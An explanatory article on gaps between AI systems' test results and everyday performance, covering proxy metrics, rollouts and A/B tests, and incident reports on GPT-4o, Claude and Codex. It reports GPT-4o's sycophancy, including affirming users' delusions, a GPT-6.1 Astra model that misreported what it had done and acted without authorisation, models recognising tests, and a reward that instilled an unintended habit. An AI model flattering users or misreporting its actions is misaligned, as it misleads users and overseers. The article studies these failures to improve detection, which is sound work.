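# Why AI systems that test well can perform worse in everyday use, and how to detect it

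## What is tested before release and what is learned afterwards

Companies that run AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and GitHub Copilot keep replacing them with newer versions. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, shipped five major updates to a single model, GPT-4o, in about a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Companies test each version before release and monitor how well it works for users afterwards. The tests have to be quick, because a version would be obsolete if its results took half a year. But much of what people want from these systems can only be judged over time. For instance, code that an assistant writes has to keep working after other programmers have changed everything around it. A version can therefore do well in every test and still disappoint in everyday use, for reasons that are largely unrelated to one another.

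Most tests the public hears about are benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored in a fixed way, that developers use to compare AI systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 110 critical studies of benchmarks for the European Commission's research centre. It notes that scores are central to releasing and marketing new models, and that several provisions of the EU's AI Act rely on benchmarks. Inside a company, a benchmark score is one early piece of evidence among several.

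### A help-desk assistant

In an invented example, a company that sells home internet connections runs an assistant in its website's chat window. The assistant uses a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies. A customer writes that the connection drops every evening. The assistant suggests restarting the router and changing a setting, the customer tries it, and the window then shows a button marked "solved". The company compares a new version of the assistant with the old one by how often customers click that button, but it cares about whether the problem is still solved after 30 days.

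The outcome is what the developer or user ultimately cares about, in this case whether the problem is still solved after 30 days. The click is a proxy metric, or what statisticians call a surrogate, which is a quickly measured quantity used in place of the outcome. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, define a proxy metric as a short-run metric that "may be informative" about long-run effects. They write "may" because the conditions for a trustworthy proxy are stricter than they look.

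Developers of AI agents (systems that write replies and also carry out tasks with software tools) already draw part of this distinction. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes an agent that tells a customer the flight is booked. The booking counts as a success only if a reservation exists in the airline's database. The equivalent check at the help desk would be whether the router has the new setting when the chat ends. Even that check comes a month before the 30-day outcome is known.

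Some real services have a less clear signal than a click on "solved". Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation that Fin, its customer-service agent, resolves. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. A conversation that a frustrated customer abandons therefore also counts as resolved, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a person. Intercom reverses the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation.

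Such definitions can also change while the service stays the same. Zendesk, a competitor, used to count only "verified" resolutions in its automated resolution rate, meaning those with some further sign that the result was complete and satisfactory. Since 18 May 2026 the rate has also included "contained" resolutions, where no human stepped in and no follow-up came, though Zendesk still bills only for verified ones. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) warned customers that their rate might go up. Zendesk recalculated up to two years of past conversations, but a manager who compared June's figure with a printout from April could still mistake the effect of the new definition for better service.

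### The usual sequence of checks

Companies name and order the checks differently, but the accounts from OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub overlap a good deal.

Testing starts with offline evaluation, which is any test run without live users, including benchmarks and companies' private test sets. The system works through stored tasks, and a grader (a program, a model or a person) decides whether each output counts as a success. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes two graders for Copilot's code suggestions. One accepts the suggestion inside a real code repository, builds the program and runs its tests. Developers don't always like code that passes, so a separate language model scores the suggestions for quality, relevance and helpfulness. GitHub runs more than 4,000 offline tests, most of them automatically. Because no users take part, a company can repeat such tests after every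 change to the code. OpenAI runs offline tests on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and describes the results as a "proxy" for how useful the model is. Companies also run safety evaluations before release. In early 2025, the ones that could block a launch at OpenAI dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user.

In hands-on testing, people who work for the company try the new version. OpenAI says its experts spend significant time talking to each new model, in what it informally calls "vibe checks". GitHub asks its own developers and some partners to compare models side by side in their daily work, and brings in specialists for particular programming languages. The testers judge qualities that are hard to score, such as tone, readability and trust. This can take weeks. For example, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) mentions several weeks of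 internal testing for one instruction added to Claude Code, its programming assistant. This kind of testing is limited because the testers are few and expert, and at Anthropic some of them were using a different build from the public one.

After that, the new version goes to production, the live service that people use, including the software and hardware around the model. Companies usually do this through a gradual rollout, releasing the version to a small share of users first and then to more if nothing goes wrong. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic's engineers deploy to small "canary" groups before everyone else.

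The fullest description of the practice is an older one, from the networking site LinkedIn. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, divide a rollout into four phases:

- a small release, to perhaps 5% of users, to limit the damage if the change is bad
- a release to half the users, where the comparison between new and old is most precise
- an optional stop at, say, 75% for a day or less, to see whether the servers cope
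- an optional holdout, a randomly chosen group (perhaps 5%) whom the company keeps on the old version, usually for more than a month, to learn whether the effect lasts

LinkedIn's experiments released a change to more users in four steps on average, each lasting about six days, for a total of nearly a month. Xu and colleagues complained that engineers waited as long at 5% of users as at 50%, although the two steps measure different things. In their example, a change costs the business 1% of its revenue. Two weeks at 10% of users would not reveal that loss, so an early release without visible problems rules out little except a severe failure.

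The half-and-half phase is an A/B test, which randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one, then compares a metric. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but a rollout need not include it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, first to a limited set of organisations, according to its release notes (OpenAI, 2026), and then over some days to paying subscribers, as 9to5Mac reported. OpenAI staggered access as a precaution because the model had crossed the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity capability. Comparing those with access to those still waiting could not show whether Astra served people better, because the organisations differed from the subscribers.

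In its A/B tests, OpenAI gives the new model to a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two side-by-side answers users prefer, and usage patterns. GitHub looks at how many suggestions developers accept, how much of the accepted text they keep, and how fast the suggestions arrive, and it ships only if the improvement is statistically significant. The people in live trials do not always represent the full range of customers. GitHub's *Evaluation models in auto for individual plans* (2026) says that Copilot may serve models still under evaluation to individual, non-enterprise users, who can switch this off in their settings.

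Sigerson and colleagues asked a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities how long A/B tests last. The typical range was three days to three months, and an earlier survey of 13 organisations, which they cite, found that most tests ran for two weeks or less. But the companies care about quarterly or yearly results. Xu and colleagues advised running tests for at least a full week, because a one-day test mostly catches heavy users and because reactions to a redesign often fade. A longer test still over-represents heavy users, though less so, because it misses anyone who does not open the service while it runs. A two-week trial at the help desk would include plenty of the customers whose connection fails every few days but hardly any of those who need help once a year.

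Monitoring begins once everybody has the new version. The company tracks error rates, complaints, ratings and samples of conversations for as long as the version is live, though it may watch closely for only a short time. OpenAI watched its April 2025 update to GPT-4o for two days, and then withdrew it for sycophancy (pleasing users at the expense of truth or their interests). Unlike earlier checks, monitoring covers all users. But as Anthropic points out, it is reactive, because users meet a problem before the company hears of it. The company also has nobody to compare them with unless it has kept some users on the old version as a holdout.

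A newer pre-release check uses recent real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes removing the old model's reply and having the new model write its own. This is still offline evaluation, but the tasks come from everyday use.

### Late, missing and unreliable feedback

What a company learns after release is feedback about the outcome, and it can fall short in ways that call for different remedies.

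Some feedback arrives long after the system acted. For example, someone might follow a chatbot's advice on a tax return in April and not hear from the tax office until November, by which time the company may have replaced the model twice.

Users give feedback on only a small share of an AI system's responses. Most people who cook from a chatbot's recipe, for example, never go back to rate it, whether dinner was good or not. Anthropic describes explicit user feedback as "sparse and self-selected" and skewed towards severe problems, so the ratings users do give are not representative of all uses.

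Feedback is noisy when it is often wrong or varies for unrelated reasons. For example, a passenger who is correctly told that a cancelled ticket doesn't qualify for a refund may press thumbs-down. Noise can hide a real fault for weeks. When users began to report worse answers from Claude in August 2025, Anthropic could not at first distinguish those reports from the usual complaints.

The help desk has all of these problems. The outcome takes 30 days to arrive, many customers close the window without clicking anything, and some click "solved" just to get rid of it.

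### Three meanings of the gap

People who say that there is a gap between an AI system's test results and its everyday performance may mean any of three things.

A system may do worse in use than in testing because the score overstated its usefulness from the start. Suppose the help-desk company tests its assistant on questions that its own staff wrote in full sentences, with the router model included, but customers write messages like "wifi down AGAIN". The assistant was never as good at its job as the score suggested. Eriksson and colleagues list this among the systemic flaws of benchmarks as a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A score can also understate what a system can do. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…".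 It scored 95% after Anthropic fixed the grading and made the software around the model less restrictive.

They may instead mean that the live system got worse after release, in which case the original score could have been fair. For example, the help-desk company might save money by letting the assistant read fewer help pages per question, which makes its answers vaguer even though the model hasn't changed. Anthropic has reported two such declines. The first, in 2025, was caused by faults in the infrastructure that serves Claude. In 2026 the cause was changes to the Claude Code product, and Anthropic writes that neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problem at first. A test run only before release can't detect later changes to the service. After the 2025 decline, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

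Or they may mean that harm occurred but no measurement could show it. A post on Intercom's user forum, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), gives an example. Intercom cancels a resolution if the customer reopens the same conversation, but if the customer emails or telephones three days later, the conversation stays "resolved". More chat data would not reveal the telephone call, so somebody has to connect the telephone records to the chats. Measurements can also miss rare behaviour. OpenAI says its replay of conversations cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a service with millions of messages a day could produce such behaviour daily.

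### From benchmark to A/B test, and from A/B test to lasting outcome

The route from a good score to a satisfied user has two steps, and each can fail while the other holds.

Almost everything changes between a benchmark and an A/B test. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026), a post on the company's developer blog, uses the example of SWE-bench, in which models fix reported bugs in popular public software. A programmer at a bank, by contrast, works on private code that the model has never seen, with in-house rules and a dozen extensions installed. The software that gives the model its instructions and context also differs, and this alone can change the results. Developers also train their models with the well-known benchmarks in mind, so scores can rise faster than usefulness. Some models recognise that they are being tested, known as evaluation awareness, and this may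 change their behaviour. Even a realistic test may not show how common a failure is. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), write that most evaluations before release give limited evidence about how often unwanted behaviour will occur in use.

The Microsoft post exaggerates when it says that a score carries "no information" about a task outside the benchmark. A few paragraphs later, it advises readers to drop models with very low scores and to treat a sharp fall between versions as a warning. That advice would make no sense if scores were uninformative. The post is more convincing when it says that benchmarks can narrow the choice of models and that a lead of a few points is a poor reason to switch.

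None of those reasons applies to the step from A/B test to lasting outcome, because the test uses real users, their own tasks and the system they will get. But the metric can be badly chosen, or the test too short. GitHub first tuned Copilot to maximise acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that programmers accept. It then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, and began to optimise also for the number of characters that programmers accept and keep. Text that they accept but soon delete raises only the acceptance rate. A/B tests probably mispredict lasting outcomes less often than the best-known failures suggest. Most of the experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop thought it rare for a change to help in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse, though they added that systematic public evidence is scarce and that the size of an effect often shifts.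 Their experience also comes mainly from feeds, search, shopping and streaming. Sigerson and colleagues say only that a similar problem may exist for chatbots.

At the help desk, one new version might do well on the stored questions but lose the A/B test because it often misunderstands how customers write. The company could have found this problem before release with better stored questions. Another version might win on both the stored questions and clicks because it tells everyone to restart the router, which restores the connection until it drops again nine days later. No improvement to the stored questions would have revealed this problem, and neither would adding more customers to a one-week test, because the connection was working on the day they clicked.

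## Incident reports from ChatGPT and Claude

OpenAI and Anthropic have published unusually detailed reports on three incidents in which ChatGPT or Claude got worse even though the new version had passed the company's checks. The incidents were the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, a run of infrastructure faults at Anthropic in August and September 2025, and three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026. The companies were reporting on themselves and chose what to disclose. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a good outside account of the GPT-4o update, drawing on the New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

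### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The rewards cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For the April update, OpenAI added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their clicks can learn to agree with users.

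The update also changed how ChatGPT handled memory (what it retains about a user from earlier conversations) and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a similar explanation. It is plausible, but OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the thumbs reward, and controlled experiments on training from ratings are better evidence for the mechanism.

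Engineers had built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers of one candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. Return visits matter because they are a slower measure than a thumbs-up. HH also generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests of behaviour. But OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not measure sycophancy, although its Model Spec (its public description of how its models should behave) discouraged it. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

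The only warning came from hands-on testing, and the two accounts differ on how clear it was. OpenAI writes that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Depending on which account is right, OpenAI's managers either had little more than a vague unease to weigh against good numbers or had the correct diagnosis and overruled it.

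OpenAI chose to launch because the users who tried the model liked it, and it has since called this the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users began complaining right away. When one user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

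Perhaps most users continued to like the update, as the A/B test predicted, but the ratings measured the wrong thing. Neither account reports that average ratings fell after the launch, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries write only that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated the update. OpenAI's first explanation also fits this reading. The company wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

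The rollback did not end the problem. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, which staff called GG. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and those included GG. OpenAI kept GG because it was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding. In March, Altman and other leaders had received many puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. If the current version is already too flattering, a slightly more flattering one looks like only a small change in an A/B test.

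OpenAI's investigators also weren't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, though they did search for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was live for only a few days, so it can't account for most of these cases, and journalists can't establish how many of the crises would have happened anyway. But thumbs-up rates would not have revealed them, because a person with a delusion may like a chatbot that affirms it.

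### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination (inventing facts), deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative or the A/B test looks good. It said it would give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy tests to its release process and improve its A/B tests. It also said it would let volunteers try some models early and announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. When using feedback, it planned to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight.

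Within months, OpenAI had a test for sycophancy. *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fixed set of messages that resemble real traffic and could provoke a sycophantic reply. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model 0.052, where lower is better, a fall of 64%. OpenAI then took a random sample of replies from early A/B tests and found that sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. Once OpenAI had built an offline test for this problem, its result roughly matched the change in real use. The agreement is a little less impressive because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, and because it decided what counted as sycophantic in both measurements.

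OpenAI has since blocked at least one launch over behaviour. In September 2026 it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Citing a Wall Street Journal report, Pearl (2026) writes in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model had improved on laziness but regressed on deception and on asking for authorisation. It wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user. OpenAI's May 2025 list of launch-blocking problems included deception, so the company kept that promise here. This case doesn't show whether it would make the harder decision to hold back a model that users love because a few testers feel uneasy.

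The commitment to long-term satisfaction is harder to check. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. HH had done well on a very similar measure. OpenAI's spokesperson defended such measures by saying that people return to a product they find useful. That is often true, but people also return to a product that flatters them.

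### Claude, August to September 2025

Anthropic's 2025 incident involved three separate bugs, which the company introduced between 5 and 26 August into the systems that run Claude. It had not changed the models themselves. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware (Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs), each of which needs its own software, and aims for the same quality on all of them.

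The longest-lasting bug sent some ordinary Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version of the model, which could read up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. Those servers answered ordinary requests less well. The bug began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load across its servers misdirected many more requests, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The problem was much rarer for customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds, where the share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

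About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server during the incident, even though the bug initially affected fewer than one request in a hundred. The share of users was much higher because programmers send many requests. If each request independently had a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of hitting the bug at least once. The errors were actually more concentrated, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-ups usually went there too. One programmer could therefore have repeated problems while a colleague noticed nothing.

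A second bug, a misconfiguration on the TPU servers from 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer to an English question might have Thai characters in the middle, and code might contain an obvious syntax error.

The most obscure of the three bugs affected how Claude picks its next word. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one at random from the most likely. On TPUs, the calculation runs across several chips, with some steps at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit. This mismatch could produce conflicting results for which token was most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the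 workaround had also been hiding a different bug, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens quickly. With some setups of the model, and when a server handled particular numbers of requests together, the shortcut could pick entirely the wrong tokens. The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

Anthropic's normal checks (benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and a release to a small group first) did not catch any of this in time. Anthropic gives several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark that scores only the final result may record a success. For example, if a corrupted token breaks a line of code, Claude may see the error message, fix the line and pass the test, but a user would have seen the mistake and waited longer. Anthropic also says it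 relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose ordinary variation can hide a small decline. Its privacy rules also limit when engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not look at the exchanges that had gone wrong.

The remaining evidence was user complaints, which Anthropic did not take as a sign of a real fault until late August. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not point to any one cause. Anthropic's initial doubts were also understandable. Willison observes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints about a model getting worse often turn out to be unfounded.

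Anthropic's public notices show how gradually it worked out what had happened. In late August it reported that Opus 4.1 had given worse answers for 56.5 hours, until 28 August, and that it had withdrawn the software responsible. The dates match the corrupted output, which went on affecting Sonnet 4 until 2 September. On 9 September, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025) that it had resolved two bugs, one of which affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Three days later it added that the second bug had also affected the older Opus 3. It did not give the 16% and 30% figures until its full report of 17 September. "A small percentage" of requests was accurate over the month, but it would have given a Claude Code user a poor idea of how likely they were to be affected.

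Anthropic fixed the bugs and replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which is slightly less efficient. It added a test for unexpected characters to its release process and developed evaluations that better distinguish a working version from a broken one. It also promised to build tools for investigating complaints while protecting users' privacy, and to run quality evaluations continuously on the live service.

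### Claude Code, March to April 2026

Six months later, users complained about Claude again, this time about Claude Code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the complaints lasted six weeks and that the symptoms varied with when people used the program and which features they relied on. Anthropic traced the problems to three changes to the product. The models and the API (the interface through which other companies' software calls Claude) were unaffected.

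In the earliest change, Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons before it acts. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, so Anthropic switched the default to medium on 4 March. In its evaluations, medium effort had led to slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, defended the choice on the forum Hacker News, calling medium effort a "sweet spot" for most users and saying the team had evaluated it carefully. But users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April.

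The evaluations had shown a small loss, but Anthropic misjudged how much it would matter to users. An average over many tasks may also hide a larger loss on the hardest ones. Fortune (2026) quotes a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", though the complaint may not have been about effort alone. Anthropic could also have misread its usage figures. Most users stayed on medium even though the company had announced the change in a dialog box and later made the setting more prominent, and it could have mistaken this for approval.

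On 26 March Anthropic introduced a bug in Claude Code while trying to save users money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can refer back to why it made each edit. It also caches recent text to make the next request cheaper, but the cache expires during a long break. Anthropic therefore decided to clear the old reasoning once when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. The bug made the program clear it again on every later turn, keeping only the latest piece. As Claude worked, it had less and less record of the reasons for its choices. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and pick odd tools. They also used up their usage limits faster than expected, probably because the deletions kept making the cache useless.

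This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle for an hour, so a test that runs a task without a break would never trigger it. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most sessions, even in the public version. The engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April. When they later had Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 review the faulty code along with the code around it, only Opus 4.7 found the bug.

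The last change was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool uses and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic added it because Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy. Anthropic tested the instruction internally for several weeks, found no regression in the evaluations it ran, and shipped it with the new model on 16 April. While investigating the complaints, its engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and measured the effect with a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

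Anthropic does not give a margin of error for the 3% drop, and a company that runs enough evaluations will find a drop in one of them by chance. The same drop in two models makes chance less likely, but the two models are closely related. Withdrawing the instruction was still sensible, since shorter answers are a small thing to give up. Anthropic had found no drop in weeks of earlier testing because it used a narrower set of tests, and it would probably not have found one by running that set for more weeks.

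Anthropic announced that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. It said it would also test every change to the system prompt with a broad set of evaluations for each model, and study the effect of each line. Any change that might reduce intelligence would get a longer trial period, more evaluations and a gradual rollout. Anthropic also improved its automated code review and reset all subscribers' usage limits.

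Anthropic doesn't explain why the continuous tests promised in 2025 didn't prevent this, but the location of the faults may be the reason. Tests that send questions straight to the model through the API would have shown no problem. To detect the lost reasoning, a test would have had to open Claude Code, leave it idle for an hour and then continue working.

### Misleading metrics and missing ones

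The incidents differ most in what would have prevented them. OpenAI's A/B test clearly favoured HH before the launch, so a larger test would only have made the company surer that users liked the model. It needed to measure something else, such as how often ChatGPT endorses a bad idea. In most of the Anthropic cases, the measurements hardly changed, so larger or more sensitive versions of the same tests might have caught the faults, as long as they covered the hardware and sessions where the faults occurred.

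| Change | Time from release to first fix | What the company's checks had shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 3 days | Good scores, a win in the A/B test, some uneasy testers |
| Claude: wrong servers | 30 days | No clear problem |
| Claude: corrupted output | 3 days on Opus, 8 on Sonnet 4 | No clear problem |
| Claude: faulty choice of words | About 9 days on Haiku 3.5, 17 on Opus 3 | No clear problem |
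| Claude Code: lower effort | 34 days | Slightly lower intelligence, much shorter waits |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | 15 days | No problem |
| Claude Code: word limit | 4 days | No problem in several weeks of testing |

Severity alone doesn't explain how fast the companies reacted. HH reached everybody within two days, and anyone could recognise its fault from a screenshot. For more than three weeks, fewer than one in a hundred requests were misdirected, and the people affected couldn't tell that their problems had the same cause. Anthropic caught the word limit quickly, but it was already investigating complaints about the earlier changes. Without those complaints, the limit might well have lasted longer.

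In a later and mostly harmless case at OpenAI, a faulty reward gave models a verbal habit without causing a sharp drop in any evaluation score. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how its models came to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, the company checked for verbal tics and found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. Months later it traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. That personality produced only 2.5% of all responses but two thirds of the mentions of goblins, and the habit spread to answers without it. By the time OpenAI found the cause, it had already started training GPT-5.5, which also mentioned goblins often. A reward can evidently change a model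 in ways that nobody thought to measure, and a more harmful habit could have spread in the same way.

### How many failures go unreported

Nobody can calculate from these reports how often a well-tested update makes an AI system worse. Companies write them about failures that were discovered and embarrassing, and seldom publish anything about updates that went well. OpenAI withdrew one of its five major updates to GPT-4o, but Altman's remark implies that at least one of the updates it kept was also too sycophantic, so a failure rate of one in five would be meaningless.

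The companies also have reasons to present these incidents favorably. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits, and in April 2026 some of Claude Code's heaviest users said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Fortune reported that users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response, and quoted a reply on X saying the company had "pretended nothing was wrong". LeadDev pointed out that Anthropic's full explanation came about seven weeks after the first change. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's statement that it never intentionally degrades its models. They have better reason to believe admissions that embarrass the companies, such as OpenAI's admission that it went ahead despite its testers' doubts.

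A user's analysis of Claude Code found that the depth of the model's reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February, before any of the three changes in Anthropic's report. In his reply, bcherny pointed to a change on 9 February that let the model decide how long to think, which he said tended to work better. He added that the analysis was probably distorted because Claude Code no longer stored the raw reasoning on users' computers. He may well be right, but the user could not check because the evidence was on Anthropic's servers.

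User complaints are an unreliable sign that a system has got worse, but dismissing them can also be a mistake. In autumn 2025, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, increasingly reported that it was getting worse, though the company saw no immediate evidence of this in its main metrics or its own use. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how a team spent a week solely on investigating the problem, working through more than 100 user reports a day. The team found no single large fault, but it did find that some older hardware performed slightly worse, that quality fell when Codex repeatedly summarised a long conversation to save space, and that a bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. People had also begun to use Codex with more complicated setups. Much of the apparent decline may therefore have come from many small causes, including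 changes in how people used it.

The team had nevertheless missed a fault that entered Codex in a release of 1 October. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch, an outside developer, describes how he found it. Codex removed certain settings before it started other software, and on some computers used for scientific work that software could then no longer find its fast mathematical libraries. It used slow ones instead, without an error message. In Fitch's test, a calculation took 2.7 seconds instead of 0.24. OpenAI's team had tested every version in that period, including the faulty ones, but presumably not on computers with that arrangement of libraries. OpenAI fixed the fault in January 2026, after Fitch had reported the cause, and thanked him in the release notes.

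Fitch and the people who saw flattery, Thai characters or a forgetful assistant all had a symptom to follow. If an update made ChatGPT slightly worse at spotting drug interactions or missed tax deductions, most of the people affected would never know, so OpenAI would receive hardly any complaints to investigate.

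## How a short-term metric can rise while the outcome falls

OpenAI had to withdraw the GPT-4o update even though users preferred it in the A/B test. Medical researchers have faced the same problem for decades. A trial that waits to see which patients survive can take years, so they often measure something quicker, such as blood pressure. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a condition for safely using such a measure in place of the final outcome, and researchers at online platforms now apply it to A/B tests.

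### The surrogacy condition

At the help desk, let T be the version of the assistant that a customer gets, S the proxy (whether the customer clicks "solved") and Y the outcome (whether the problem is still solved after 30 days). X is what the company knew about the customer beforehand, such as the router model. For averages, the condition is:

E[Y | T, S, X] = E[Y | S, X]

E[Y | …] means the average of Y among people who share the characteristics listed after the bar. In words, once the company knows the type of customer and whether they clicked, also knowing the version must not improve its forecast of the 30-day outcome. For example, if 90% of the customers who clicked under the old version still have a working connection a month later, then 90% of similar customers who click under the new version must too.

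If that holds, the company can apply success rates from last year's records to this week's clicks. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) also requires comparability, which means that the link between S and Y must be the same in the old records as in the new experiment.

The condition fails if the change affects Y other than through S. Suppose the new assistant also advises people to turn off their router's automatic updates. They click "solved" as often as before, but three weeks later some of the routers fail. A permanent change nearly always affects Y in other ways, because it keeps acting after the company has measured S. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied this problem at the Chinese social network WeChat in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*. They note that older surrogate methods suit a one-off treatment, such as a job training course, whereas a product update stays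 in place. A help-desk customer who returns in the third week talks to the new version again, and that second conversation can change the 30-day outcome but not the first click. People's reactions also change over time, because some features attract attention only while they are new and others become useful only after users have learned them.

It also fails if a hidden cause drives both S and Y. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of free time on a streaming service. People with more free time watch more and are more likely to keep their subscription, so a company that compares heavy and light viewers will overestimate how much extra viewing improves retention. This can happen even if the whole effect of a change passes through S. At the help desk, the hidden cause could be how hard the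 fault is. If mostly people with simple faults click under the old version, and the new version also persuades people with difficult faults to click, a click becomes weaker evidence of a lasting solution.

### More clicks and fewer lasting solutions

Suppose that four fifths of the help desk's cases are easy and one fifth are hard, and that the new version performs as follows.

| Cases | Share | "Solved" clicks, old → new | Still solved after 30 days, old → new |
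|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 90% → 95% | 88% → 88% |
| Hard | 20% | 50% → 60% | 45% → 30% |
| All | 100% | 82% → 88% | 79.4% → 76.4% |

For every 1,000 customers, the new version produces 60 more clicks and 30 fewer lasting solutions. It might tell everyone to restart the router, even when the fault is a damaged cable that the old version would sometimes have gone on to find.

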